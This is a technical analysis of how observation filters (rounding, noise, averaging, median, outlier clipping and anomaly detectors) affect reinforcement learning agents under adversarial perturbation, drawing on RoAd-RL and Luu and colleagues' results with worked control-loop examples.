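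Other releases declare different bounds. The documentation for Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant with several separate rewards, lists positions of ±90 for version 2, and positions of ±2.5 and velocities of ±10 for version 3. With bounds of ±90, the permitted positions nearest to zero would be −6 and 6, so the rounded position would show only which side of the pad the lander was on. The DQN lander kept roughly half its normal score with rounding, which would be surprising if its position readings were that poor. The software might also treat every number like a pixel, with R = 1. The largest error would then be 0.033, below the strongest attack but above the others. The size of the error remains uncertain by a factor of ten, which could be resolved by checking the source code or the settings file.

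### Small changes near a boundary

Rounding removes a perturbation only if the perturbed number still rounds to the same value as the true one. When the true number is near the midpoint between two permitted values, a tiny perturbation can make it round to the other value, which changes the observation by the whole gap between them. For a velocity rounded over the range ±5, an attack of 0.005 can become a change of 0.67, which is 133 times as large.

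Such crossings are rare. Suppose the true number is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries. An attack of size ε, smaller than the gap, crosses a boundary with probability ε/Δ and then moves the number by Δ, so the average change is

(ε/Δ) · Δ = ε

This is exactly the change the attack would have made without rounding. On that assumption, rounding replaces the attack's small, steady changes with occasional large ones, without weakening the attack on average.

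By the same calculation, rounding should work well when the true values cluster far from any boundary. For example, with sixteen values between 0 and 1, rounding erases any change to the leg contacts smaller than 0.033. Many Atari games draw large areas in a few flat colours, and rounding removes a small attack on those colours if they sit well inside their rounding intervals.

A lander's motion has nearly the opposite property. Sixteen evenly spaced values over a symmetric range don't include zero, so zero is itself a boundary. A good landing ends with the horizontal position, the speed and the tilt all close to zero. In the most delicate part of the flight, the slightest drift can flip a velocity reading from −0.33 to 0.33, with no attacker involved. (A grid that included zero would avoid this particular problem.)

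The LunarLander code includes a simple hand-written controller that shows how such an error can change an action. The controller uses the craft's position, velocity and tilt to compute how strongly it should turn, and may fire a side engine when the result exceeds 0.05 in either direction. If the craft hangs level and motionless, the result is zero and all engines stay off. Rounding the angular velocity from 0 to 0.33 moves the result by 0.33, more than six times the threshold, so the controller acts to correct a rotation that isn't happening.

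An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can also trigger the engine, but only by altering several numbers in a harmful combination, which moves the result by up to 0.11. The worst combination of rounding errors moves it by 0.63. A trained network landing the same craft may respond quite differently from this controller.

### Observations unlike those in training

A policy trained on exact observations has had no chance to learn what a rounded one means. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound that separates this mismatch from the effect of the attack. Write Tₜ for the transform applied to observations during training and T_d for the one applied at deployment. Either may be the identity, which changes nothing. Their Proposition 1 is

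max over s of [V_train(s) − V_attacked(s)] ≤ ζ · max over s and s̃ of ‖Tₜ(s) − T_d(s̃)‖₂

Here s is a true state and s̃ is any observation the attacker can produce from it within the budget. V_train(s) is the expected discounted return from s with the training-time transform and no attack. V_attacked(s) is the expected discounted return from s with the deployment-time transform under the most damaging attack. The constant ζ doesn't depend on the transforms.

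The proof has three steps:

1. An earlier theorem bounds the loss of return by a constant times the largest difference that the attack can make to the policy's distribution over actions. The measure of difference is total variation distance.
2. For two normal distributions with the same variance, that distance is at most a constant times the distance between their means.
3. Luu and colleagues assume that the policy is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in its input can change its mean action only in proportion. The distance between the means is then at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs.

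Inserting the transforms gives the bound. Its consequences for rounding depend on where the rounding takes place.

| Situation | Distance in the bound |
|---|---|
| No rounding, attack | The attack itself |
| Rounding at deployment only, no attack | The rounding error |
| Rounding in training and at deployment, no attack | Zero |
| Rounding in both, attack | Up to a whole gap or more in each number |

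For the lander without rounding, the strongest ℓ∞ attack gives a distance of 0.05·√8, or about 0.14. With rounding at deployment and no attacker, the largest distance is 0.19 if every number ranges from −1 to 1, and 0.63 with the declared bounds of version 2. The bound therefore allows a larger loss from rounding alone than from the attack alone, which is the pattern in claim (b).

The upper bound allows for harm but doesn't prove that any occurs. Rounding that never changed the policy's action would do no harm, however large the distance. The result also assumes that the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance. This excludes DQN, which has no such distribution, and SAC, whose variance changes with the state. The bound is looser for a policy that responds more abruptly, because the formula for ζ includes the Lipschitz constant, even though Luu and colleagues describe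 ζ as independent of the policy.

Rescaling shows the effect of mismatch more clearly because it need not discard any information. RoAd-RL's normalise-and-clip filter rescales observations using the environment's bounds. If it divides by those bounds, a velocity of 1.0 with a bound of 5 reaches the policy as 0.2, a change of 0.8, which is sixteen times the size of the strongest attack. A policy trained on rescaled observations could learn to give velocity five times the weight, but one trained on raw observations will behave as though the craft were moving at a fifth of its speed.

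The hand-written controller again shows the effect. Suppose the craft is directly above the pad at a height of 0.2 and its vertical velocity reads −0.5. The controller fires the main engine to slow the descent. After rescaling, the height becomes 0.13 and the velocity −0.1, and the engine stays off. Rescaling also doesn't protect against the attack, because it shrinks the perturbation and the useful signal by the same factor. Without published scores, we don't know how much the filter hurts the RoAd-RL agents.

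### Training with the transform in place

The obvious remedy is to train the policy on the transformed observations it will receive later. Luu and colleagues did this with SAC agents on five simulated control tasks. The two transforms were rounding to evenly spaced values and vector quantisation, which replaces the entire observation with the nearest entry in a learned list of 100,000 to 500,000 typical observations.

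The table gives average returns over five training runs. The attack is PA-AD, the strongest in the study, which uses reinforcement learning to find damaging perturbations. One version of the attack ignores the transform, and the other accounts for it.

| Task and ℓ∞ budget | Transform | No attack | Attacker ignores transform | Attacker uses transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.15 | None | 6859 | −962 | −962 |
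| | Rounding | 6543 | 899 | 719 |
| | Vector quantisation | 4785 | 4569 | 4103 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | None | 3476 | 1028 | 1028 |
| | Rounding | 3516 | 1774 | 1521 |
| | Vector quantisation | 3253 | 2997 | 2634 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | None | 6242 | 1782 | 1782 |
| | Rounding | 6266 | 5968 | 4019 |
| | Vector quantisation | 5455 | 5211 | 5193 |
| Inverted Pendulum, 0.3 | None | 1000 | 188 | 188 |
| | Rounding | 1000 | 789 | 223 |
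| | Vector quantisation | 1000 | 703 | 597 |
| Reacher, 1.0 | None | −3.68 | −21.36 | −21.36 |
| | Rounding | −3.76 | −17.30 | −19.91 |
| | Vector quantisation | −4.46 | −14.10 | −14.90 |

Under this attack, both claims are false for both transforms on all five tasks. Without an attack, rounding reduces the agent's return by almost nothing. The largest apparent drop, 316 points on Ant, is smaller than the standard deviation of 506 between training runs. Vector quantisation protects better in most cases but lowers the return without an attack by 30 per cent on Ant and 13 per cent on Walker2d. Training with the transform can't restore information that the transform has removed.

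That loss of reward is large enough to make both claims true when the disturbance is weak. When Luu and colleagues added random perturbations within the same budgets, the undefended agents still earned 5637 on Ant and 6067 on Walker2d. Agents with vector quantisation earned only 4785 and 5455 without any disturbance, and slightly less with it.

Tuning also helps explain why rounding did little harm in this study. Luu and colleagues tried several gaps for each task and kept the best. On Hopper, very wide gaps caused a steep fall in clean return, and gaps of 0.05 gave little protection. RoAd-RL uses 4-bit rounding for every task. Separating the benefit of tuning from that of training with the transform would require testing the same policy, with the same gaps, but with rounding added only at deployment. Luu and colleagues didn't run this test for rounding. Their results are good evidence that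 rounding can do little harm, but weaker evidence that the mismatch between training and deployment caused the harm in RoAd-RL.

Proposition 1 doesn't fully explain the gains either. On Hopper, the gap between rounded values was 0.15 and the attack budget was 0.075. If a state is near a rounding boundary, an attack can therefore change each rounded number by 0.15, twice as much as without rounding. Rounding doubles the distance in the bound, yet it raises the measured return under attack from 1028 to 1774. The return can rise because it depends on the states the agent visits rather than on the worst possible state, which determines the bound.

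There is more direct evidence that distance matters on average. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 on three tasks between how far attacks moved the transformed observations and the proportion of return lost.

The same study shows that a small number of permitted values need not be a problem. Each number in the observation had its own learned list of only 8 or 16 permitted values, placed where values commonly occurred. RoAd-RL's 4 bits also allow 16 values. On a scale that averages normalised return over several attack strengths, Ant scored 44.8 with no transform, 44.7 with evenly spaced rounding and 53.2 with the learned values. The position of the permitted values seems to matter as well as their number, though having too few still lowered clean return.

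Results from Atari support the idea that images tolerate rounding well. In Freeway, Luu and colleagues report a clean score of 33.9 without rounding and 33.2 with it. A PGD attack of 3/255, about three brightness levels, reduced the undefended agent's score to zero, but the agent with rounding still scored 32.7. In Pong, an agent with rounding scored 20.9 without an attack and 14.7 under an attack of 5/255, but at 10/255 it lost every point. The paper lists the undefended Pong agent's clean score as −21, the worst possible, which is probably a misprint, so it is unclear how much rounding alone lowers the score in that game.

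A transform applied only at deployment can also have little effect on the clean return if its output is close to the original observation. Luu and colleagues tested this in their study of the five control tasks, using denoisers trained to reconstruct true states from attacked ones. Adding a denoiser to a finished policy lowered the clean return by about 13 per cent on Ant and by less than 1 per cent on Walker2d. However, a denoiser is a neural network, and an attacker can exploit it. On Inverted Pendulum, one attack left the undefended agent with 736 points. When the attacker could compute gradients through the denoiser too, the agent with one of the two denoisers earned 241, so claim (a) is true in that case.

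### One noisy draw per step

Noise distorts observations differently, since it removes nothing systematically and changes at every step. Mohan and colleagues describe RoAd-RL's noise filter (standard deviation σ = 0.01) as randomised smoothing. But unlike the smoothing that Sun and colleagues tested, it gives the policy only one noisy copy of each observation, so the agent gets the noise without the averaging that could cancel it.

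In a linear function, a single draw of random noise can't remove an attack, because the attack shifts the output by the same amount whatever the noise is. Noise can help where the network's response is sharply curved and the attacked observation lies in a small region of wrong answers, because the noise may move it out of that region. Mohan and colleagues suggest that noise of 0.01 is too weak to dominate their larger attacks, which would explain why it helps so little but not why it lowers the score.

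Across the lander's eight numbers, the noise has a typical length of 0.01·√8, or 0.028, the same as an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.01. Random noise does less damage than an aimed attack of equal length, but how much less depends on the size of the observation. In the linear example, with σ equal to ε, the attack shifts the output √n times as far as the noise typically does, which is 168 times as far for Atari frames and 2.8 times for the lander. Noise that looks harmless therefore comes much closer to matching the attack's effect when the observation is small.

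This arithmetic doesn't explain the SAC lander's results. FGSM alone lowers its score by 0.033, and adding noise lowers it by a further 0.140. Part of the reason may be that attacks against SAC are limited by their ℓ2 norm, and the noise has a larger ℓ2 norm than the attack at budgets of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025. FGSM may also perturb this agent's observations in a poorly chosen direction, since PGD lowers its score far more. The trained network is presumably more sensitive to noise than the hand-written controller. Noise of this size would hardly affect that controller because, with the leg readings left exact, its turning signal would have to stray four standard deviations from zero to trigger a side engine.

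### Many draws and a guarantee

For an agent with a few discrete actions, one version of randomised smoothing runs the policy on noisy copies of the observation and selects the most frequent action. Another averages the Q-values across the copies and selects the action with the highest average. Both require extra computation, but they let the operator calculate a certified radius within which no change to the observation can alter the chosen action.

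For the vote, let p be the probability that the winning action comes first on a random noisy copy, and suppose that p exceeds one half. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If an attacker moves the observation by a distance δ in the ℓ2 norm, the winning action's probability can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

The reason is that the noisy copies of the original and the attacked observation overlap. When δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds of copies are nearly the same, so the votes must be similar whatever network produced them. The worst case is a network whose answer changes across a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, and the formula describes that case. The action keeps its majority as long as this probability exceeds one half, which gives

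certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With p = 0.9, the radius is 1.28σ, so RoAd-RL's noise level of 0.01 would certify a distance of only 0.013, even with unlimited draws. The next table gives the noise needed to cover an attack that changes every number by the full budget, assuming the winning action still gets 90 per cent of the votes.

| Observation | ℓ∞ budget | Length of the full attack | σ needed |
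|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, 8 numbers | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Highway, 25 numbers | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Atari, 28,224 pixels | 0.01 | 1.68 | 1.31 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 1.31 would obscure an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1. A more realistic standard deviation of 0.1, with the winning action taking 99.9 per cent of the votes, gives a radius of 0.31. Spread evenly over the image, that radius allows each pixel to change by 0.0018, which is less than half of one brightness level.

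Adding more noise enlarges the certified radius only while one action still wins the vote clearly, and it also changes what the agent does when nobody attacks. With σ = 0.11, and again with exact leg readings, the hand-written controller correctly does nothing for a level, motionless craft on only about 18 per cent of noisy copies. On the others it fires an engine, so doing nothing loses the vote. Drawing more noisy copies makes the result of the vote more certain but doesn't improve it, because the smoothed policy is a different policy from the original. Even a useless policy can have an unlimited certified radius if it ignores its observations.

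Estimating p from a limited number of draws also reduces the radius. If an action wins 90 per cent of 1,000 draws, the operator can't assume that p is exactly 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees only that p is at least 0.84 with 99.9 per cent confidence. The radius then falls from 1.28σ to about σ, even though the operator has evaluated the network 1,000 times for a single action.

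A certificate for one action also does not directly guarantee any level of return. If every action in an episode has a certificate that covers the attack, the smoothed agent takes the same actions when attacked as it would without the attack, and earns the same return, given the same chance events in the environment. The guarantee therefore preserves C₁, the clean return with the defence, which may be far below C₀.

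In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, smoothing reduced clean reward far more for the Atari agents than for the simulated walkers. One possible reason is that the walkers use continuous actions. Where a policy's response is roughly linear, positive and negative noise change the action in opposite directions, so averaging cancels the changes. The Atari agents choose between discrete actions, and averaging blurs the thresholds between those choices.

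Proposition 1 suggests training the policy on noisy observations if it will later act on them. Training against attacks instead did not help agents cope with smoothing in the Atari experiment. When Sun and colleagues added smoothing, the plain DQN agent kept 42 per cent of its clean reward, while the three agents trained against attacks kept 29 to 36 per cent.

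## Why can averaging observations over time hurt the agent?

In RoAd-RL, averaging the last three observations helped the SAC lander but nearly halved the SAC driver's score on Highway. Rounding harmed the lander badly and the driver very little. Averaging probably hurt the driver because it mixes in old observations, so the agent reacts partly to where things were a moment ago. Mohan and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and the way Highway lists nearby cars suggests another.

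### What the two filters remove

If oₜ is the observation at step t, RoAd-RL's moving average passes on

fₜ = (oₜ + oₜ₋₁ + oₜ₋₂) / 3

The median filter takes the last five values of each number in the observation and outputs the median. The table shows how much of a disturbance gets through each filter when the true value stays constant.

| Disturbance | 3-step average | 5-step median |
|---|---|---|
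| Independent normal noise, standard deviation σ | 0.58σ | 0.54σ |
| A change of δ that lasts one step | δ/3, for three steps | None |
| A change of ε that stays the same | ε | ε |
| A change of ε that flips sign at every step | ε/3 | ε |

Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging w of them divides their standard deviation by √w. But averaging doesn't shrink a perturbation that stays the same from step to step, however long the window. It removes part of an FGSM attack only when the signs of the perturbations change. The attacker picks those signs from the gradient, which may keep its sign for many steps while a lander drifts slowly.

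The average scored higher than the median in five of the six LunarLander rows for DQN and SAC. Mohan and colleagues infer that the perturbations were correlated over time, which would make the median's rejection of outliers less useful. But strong correlation makes the average less effective too. Perturbations that often change sign would also favour the average, as the last row of the table shows, and so would the median's longer delay.

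### The cost is delay

Suppose a number has changed by v at every step and is now o. Its last three values are o, o − v and o − 2v, and their mean is o − v, the true value one step ago. The median of the last five values is o − 2v, the true value two steps ago. In general, taking the mean or median over a window of w steps delays a steadily changing number by (w − 1)/2 steps.

The average is therefore wrong by v and the median by 2v, even when nobody attacks. RoAd-RL's largest attack budget is 0.05. The average's error exceeds that when v is above 0.05, and the median's error exceeds it when v is above 0.025.

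Sudden changes cause a different error. When a lander's leg touches the ground, its contact reading jumps from 0 to 1. The average rises to 0.33, then 0.67, then 1, although the policy was never trained on fractional contact readings. The median stays at 0 for two more steps and then changes to 1.

### Why delay causes overshoot

A feedback loop corrects an error, measures what remains and corrects again. If the measurement is late, the controller keeps correcting an error it has already removed.

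For a simple example, let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step a controller moves the car by k times the distance it reads, in the opposite direction:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k · (reading at step t)

The table follows a car that has been sitting at x = 1 when the controller switches on, with k = 0.8.

| Step | No filter | 3-step average | 5-step median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
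| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.60 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −1.56 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −1.08 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.51 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 1.68 |

At step 1 the car is nearly centred, but the average is still 0.73, so the controller pushes the car across the line. The car overshoots by 60 per cent of the original error before settling. With the median, each swing is about 8 per cent larger than the last, so the car never settles.

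The more strongly a loop corrects, the less delay it can tolerate. Without a filter, this loop settles for any k between 0 and 2. With the average, k must stay below 1.5. A pure delay of one step requires a k below 1, because it lacks the average's damping of rapid swings. Both filters have little effect on a gentle controller. With k = 0.2, the average causes no overshoot and the median causes an overshoot of about 4 per cent.

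In the same loop, noise and rounding cause errors in proportion to their size, whereas a delay can make the loop amplify its own corrections. With k = 0.8 and no delay, if every reading is wrong by at most e, the car eventually stays within e of the centre. Independent noise with a standard deviation of σ makes the car wander with a standard deviation of about 0.8σ. An agent could therefore tolerate fairly large errors from noise or rounding and still fail with a small delay. A trained policy is more complicated than this controller, but it also learned how strongly to react by training on observations that arrived on time.

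### Delay in reinforcement learning experiments

Research on delay usually studies a pure lag. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) writes this as oₜ = sₜ₋τ, where the agent observes the true state from τ steps ago, and says performance may fall significantly if the system changes quickly. Delay can also arise while the agent computes an action or before the action takes effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), only the total of these delays matters for decisions. If so, a filter's lag adds to any lag already in the system, and experiments on delayed actions are also evidence about delayed observations.

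*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) tested observation delays and action delays of 0 to 20 steps on four tasks, using two actor-critic algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The two kinds of delay had similar effects on the return. Both did more harm than reward delays; an agent can still credit a late reward to the right action. The study measured returns after training had converged with the delay in place, so the agents had already had the chance to adapt. A policy that first encounters a delay at deployment would probably lose more.

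The loss can rise abruptly as the delay grows. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) proves that in some tasks a delay of d steps causes no loss, but a delay of d + 1 steps causes a substantial one. In the proof's example, the agent must match its action to the initial state. It learns that state just in time when the delay is d steps, but with one more step it has to guess, and any policy has a one-in-two chance of missing the best action. Emergency braking has the same structure, since a warning is useful only while the brakes can still stop the car in time.

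Agents can learn to compensate for a delay they know about. A common method adds recent history to the observation, so that the policy can work out what has happened since the last state it saw. The algorithm in *Blind Decision Making* (2020) takes the latest available state and the actions taken after it, estimates the current state, and picks the best action for that estimate. It collected more reward than an earlier method in two small tasks, Frozen Lake and Cart Pole, when the expected delays were long. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a dissertation, instead examines how an agent in a delayed environment can learn to imitate an expert that has no delay.

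RoAd-RL's agents had no such training, though it would probably help. For instance, a lander observes its own velocity, so it could learn to project an old position forward. But compensation is limited as a defence, because a policy that remembers enough filtered observations can use 3(fₜ − fₜ₋₁) = oₜ − oₜ₋₃ to reconstruct the raw ones, including the attacker's perturbations.

### How much time does one step represent?

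A one-step delay matters more when steps are longer. The code for LunarLander-v2, which the software library Plangym reproduces, runs at 50 steps per second, so the average delays the lander's readings by 0.02 seconds and the median by 0.04 seconds.

In free fall, the code's gravity and scaling change the vertical velocity reading by about 0.027 per step, so the average is off by 0.027 and the median by 0.053, which is slightly more than the strongest attack. But rounding can shift the same reading by 0.33 if it uses the declared bounds. The lander can also correct itself 50 times a second, and small velocity errors take time to become large position errors, so it is unsurprising that the landers tolerate averaging.

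Steps on Highway are usually much longer. According to Farama Foundation's *Highway*, the documentation for the task, the agent makes one decision per second by default. At that rate, the average delays observations by one second and the median by two. According to Farama Foundation's *Make your own environment*, the agent observes cars up to 200 metres away, and the observation divides distances by 200 metres. If the agent closes on another car at 10 metres per second, the distance reading changes by 0.05 per step. The average then places that car 10 metres too far away, and the median 20 metres.

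The SAC driver can't have used all of these defaults. In Farama Foundation's code for the task, the default reward is at most 1 per decision, so an episode of 40 decisions can return at most 40. Mohan and colleagues report that SAC's best average return in training was 163.5. Unless they changed the reward, SAC's episodes contained at least 164 decisions.

If those episodes still lasted 40 seconds, each step took at most 0.24 seconds. In the example above, the average would misplace the other car by up to 2.4 metres and the median by up to 4.9 metres. Longer episodes would allow longer steps. Neither the RoAd-RL paper nor its software documentation gives the setting, so the delay could be a quarter of a second or less, or a full second.

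### Why the drivers might differ

Delay would also explain why averaging changes the DQN driver's score by less than 0.01. The DQN driver chooses among manoeuvres, such as moving one lane to the left or speeding up, and the simulator's controller does the steering. In the Farama Foundation code, the simulation advances 15 times between decisions by default, and the controller uses the car's true position throughout. Averaging can therefore delay a decision to change lanes but can't disrupt the steering. The SAC driver has continuous actions and does its own steering, which therefore depends on the averaged observations.

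Mohan and colleagues attribute the SAC driver's losses to distorted observations, especially for agents with continuous actions. This doesn't explain why noise and rounding, which also distort observations, do the driver so little harm. The noise may simply be too small. On a four-lane road, one lane corresponds to 0.25 in the observation, so noise of 0.01 is a twenty-fifth of a lane sideways. For distance ahead, the same noise is 2 metres.

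Rounding to 4 bits is more puzzling because it lowers the SAC driver's score by only about 2 per cent. Over a range from −1 to 1, neighbouring 4-bit values are 0.133 apart, which is about half a lane or 27 metres of distance. If the driver's readings were that coarse, the size of the errors couldn't explain why averaging does so much more damage, and an effect on the steering loop would be more plausible. But the actual range is unknown. Farama Foundation's observation code declares infinite bounds, which a rounding filter can't divide into 16 values, so RoAd-RL must either use another range or leave these numbers unrounded.

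The SAC driver's results fit the delay explanation poorly. Its mean score is 0.54 with either filter, even though the median delays a steadily changing number twice as long as the average does. Delay could still be the cause if even the shorter delay makes the car crash or leave the road. A crash ends the episode and the default reward off the road is zero, so a longer delay might then reduce the score only slightly more. Episode lengths and crash rates would show whether this happened.

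### When a filter blends two cars

The rival explanation depends on what each number in the observation refers to. Farama Foundation's *Observations* describes Highway's observation as a table with one row per vehicle. By default, the table has five rows of five numbers, which matches the 25 numbers in RoAd-RL. Each row records whether a vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its velocity in both directions. The first row is always the agent's own car.

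The other rows can switch from one car to another in a single step, when the agent overtakes a car or one car becomes nearer than another. This happens because the code in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.road* sorts nearby cars by their distance along the lane at each step and keeps the closest. With the default settings, it also drops any car more than two vehicle lengths behind.

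A filter that averages the row then mixes two vehicles. Suppose the nearest car is one lane to the side, at 0.25, for two steps, and at the third step the nearest car is directly ahead, at 0. The average is 0.17, which puts the nearest car two-thirds of a lane to the side, where there may be no car. A median filter treats each number separately, so it may combine the distance of one car with the lane of another. Noise and rounding use only the current observation and never mix cars this way, so mixing is also consistent with the contrast between the filters.

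Such errors plausibly matter to the policy. Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that the output of an ordinary multilayer network depends on the order of the vehicles, so the network treats the same cars in a different order as a new scene. It gives this as a possible reason why agents trained on these observations drive less well than they could.

Blending alone does not easily explain why the DQN driver's score hardly changes, since its rows should switch between cars in the same way as the SAC driver's. This favours delay, but only slightly. The DQN driver also loses just 2 per cent with the detector that ruins the SAC driver, so its policy may pay little attention to other cars. The two drivers may also have used different step lengths. Delay and blending could both harm the SAC driver, because a moving average delays every row and blends some of them.

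### An experiment to separate them

Two changes to the filter would separate the explanations. Neither requires retraining the SAC driver, and both work best with no attack.

| Observation given to the policy | If delay does the harm | If blending does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The complete observation from one step ago | Score falls | Score holds up |
| An average that follows each car rather than each row | Score stays low | Score recovers |

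The observation from one step earlier is out of date, but each of its rows still describes a single real car. Averaging each car's values separately would still introduce a lag, but it would not mix different cars together. This would require a rule for cars that have just appeared, as well as vehicle identities, which the simulator has but does not include in the observation.

Averaging only the first row would be a further check. That row always describes the agent's own car, so blending couldn't explain a drop in score. If the score still fell to about 0.54, the delay in the agent's information about its own motion would be enough to explain the damage.

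## Why do detectors and outlier filters do the most damage?

Outlier clipping and the detector have the lowest scores in RoAd-RL, and every lander averaged a negative return with either one. Both defences compare each new observation with recent ones and override it if it differs too much. This can remove a crude attack, but a touchdown or the agent's own correction also changes the observation suddenly. The explanations below are hypotheses about RoAd-RL, because Mohan and colleagues didn't test why these defences failed.

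### How outlier clipping handles a touchdown

Outlier clipping treats each number in the observation separately. It measures spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of recent values from their median. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It finds the median, m, of the last w values.
2. It computes how far each of those values lies from m. The median of these distances is the MAD.
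3. It passes on the new value if that lies between m − 4·MAD and m + 4·MAD. Otherwise, it passes on the nearer limit.

For example, if the last five values are 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.16, the median is 0.13 and the MAD is 0.02. The limits are then 0.05 and 0.21, so a reading of 0.50 becomes 0.21. One extreme value among the five would hardly move these limits, which is the main reason to use medians.

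The filter lets a steady change through, however fast it is. Suppose a number changes by v at every step and is now o. The previous five values run from o − 5v to o − v, with a median of o − 3v and a MAD of v. The new value is 3 MADs from the median, within the filter's limit of 4. For other odd windows of three or more values, the distance is between 2 and 2.5 MADs.

The filter can remove a real, sudden change that follows a quiet period. While a lander is in the air, each leg-contact reading stays at 0, so the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are both 0. The filter's upper and lower limits are then also 0. When the leg touches the ground and the reading changes to 1, the filter clips it back to 0.

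If the filter stores the raw readings, the 1s gradually fill the window and the median becomes 1. If it stores its own output instead, it adds another 0 at every step, and the filtered reading stays at 0 for as long as the leg is on the ground.

The table shows this for a window of five previous values. It also shows a craft that has hardly been turning, with recent angular velocities of 0, 0.001, 0, −0.001 and 0.001. A side engine then changes the reading to 0.05, and it stays there.

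| Steps since the change | Leg contact (true value 1), raw values stored | Leg contact, outputs stored | Rotation (true value 0.050), raw values stored | Rotation, outputs stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
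| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The rotation reading eventually recovers in both versions because its small fluctuations keep the MAD above zero. The contact reading has no fluctuations, so it never recovers if the filter stores its own output. Some programmers set a tiny minimum for the MAD to avoid this, but if the filter stores its output, the contact reading would still rise far too slowly, by four times that minimum about every three steps.

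The contact readings are the clearest example, but they probably aren't the main cause of the low scores, since they change only at the end of a good flight. Clipped velocities and rotations could do harm much earlier, because a sensible policy will fire an engine again if the observation barely changes after the first firing.

The effect also depends on the measure of spread, which is the standard deviation in the software documentation by Mohan and colleagues, and on details they don't give, including the window length and whether the filter stores raw values. With five raw values and a limit of 4 standard deviations, the contact reading would be wrong for only one step, because a single 1 among four zeros raises the standard deviation to 0.4 and the upper limit to 1.8. If the filter stores its outputs instead, the standard deviation stays at zero and the reading is again stuck at 0.

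### How a detector freezes the observation

RoAd-RL's detector computes statistics from a rolling buffer of recent observations and uses them to flag suspicious new ones. When it flags an observation, the policy receives the most recent one that the detector did not flag. This replaces the whole observation, whereas clipping changes only the numbers that cross a limit. One odd velocity reading can therefore leave the policy without current height and tilt readings as well.

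A single false alarm can start a loop:

1. The detector flags a genuine observation and substitutes an older one.
2. The policy acts on the old observation.
3. The true state moves further from the old observation.
4. The next genuine observation differs even more from the buffer, so the detector flags it too.

The lane-keeping controller from the previous section again corrects 0.8 of the distance it reads at each step. The car has been sitting at a distance of 1, so the detector's buffer contains only ones. The controller's first correction brings the car to 0.20, which the detector wrongly flags as an anomaly.

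| Step | Position without a detector | Position with a detector | Reading the detector passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −1.40 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −2.20 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −3.00 | 1.00 |

With the averaging filter, the same car overshot and then settled. Here, even with no attacker, it moves steadily away from the centre because the controller keeps repeating its first correction.

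Whether the loop ends depends on what enters the buffer. If the detector stores every raw observation, the buffer eventually adapts to the new situation. If it stores only accepted observations, the buffer stops changing at the first alarm, and the freeze lasts until the true state happens to return to where it was. Storing the substitutes is worse, because the buffer fills with identical copies and its measured spread shrinks towards zero, so even a near-perfect match may trigger an alarm.

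A correct alarm can start the same loop. In RoAd-RL, the attacker perturbs the observation at every step, so at any budget above zero there is no clean observation to fall back on. A perfect detector would flag every observation and freeze the agent's input at the start of the episode. An undefended agent would do better, because no number in the attacked observation is wrong by more than 0.05. In free fall, a frozen reading of a lander's vertical velocity is wrong by more than 0.05 after two steps and by about 0.53 after 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. Freezing makes more sense against a brief, large attack.

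The policy also cannot easily detect that an observation is stale. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on recorded LunarLander flights, some altered by replacing observations with ones from up to ten steps earlier. The best detector separated the delayed observations from normal ones only moderately well, because each delayed observation is itself an ordinary one.

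The loop would explain several features of the RoAd-RL scores. With the detector, the DQN lander does equally badly under all three attacks, which fits an early freeze. On Highway, the detector has a mild effect on the DQN driver and a severe effect on the SAC driver, which also fits. A frozen DQN driver repeats one manoeuvre while the simulator keeps the car in its lane, whereas a frozen SAC driver repeats one steering command, so the car soon leaves the road unless the wheels happen to be straight. The loop doesn't explain why the DQN lander scores so much lower than the SAC lander, though the result may depend on which engine was firing when the freeze began.

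Mohan and colleagues attribute the harm to distortions from "stateful" defences, which remember earlier observations. But the averaging and median filters also remember earlier observations, and they did the landers little or no harm. These filters always include current raw readings and forget old ones after a fixed number of steps, so a wrong output can't sustain itself. Mohan and colleagues' point about continuous actions, mentioned earlier, doesn't explain the detector's worst reliable scores either, because those came from the DQN lander, which uses discrete actions.

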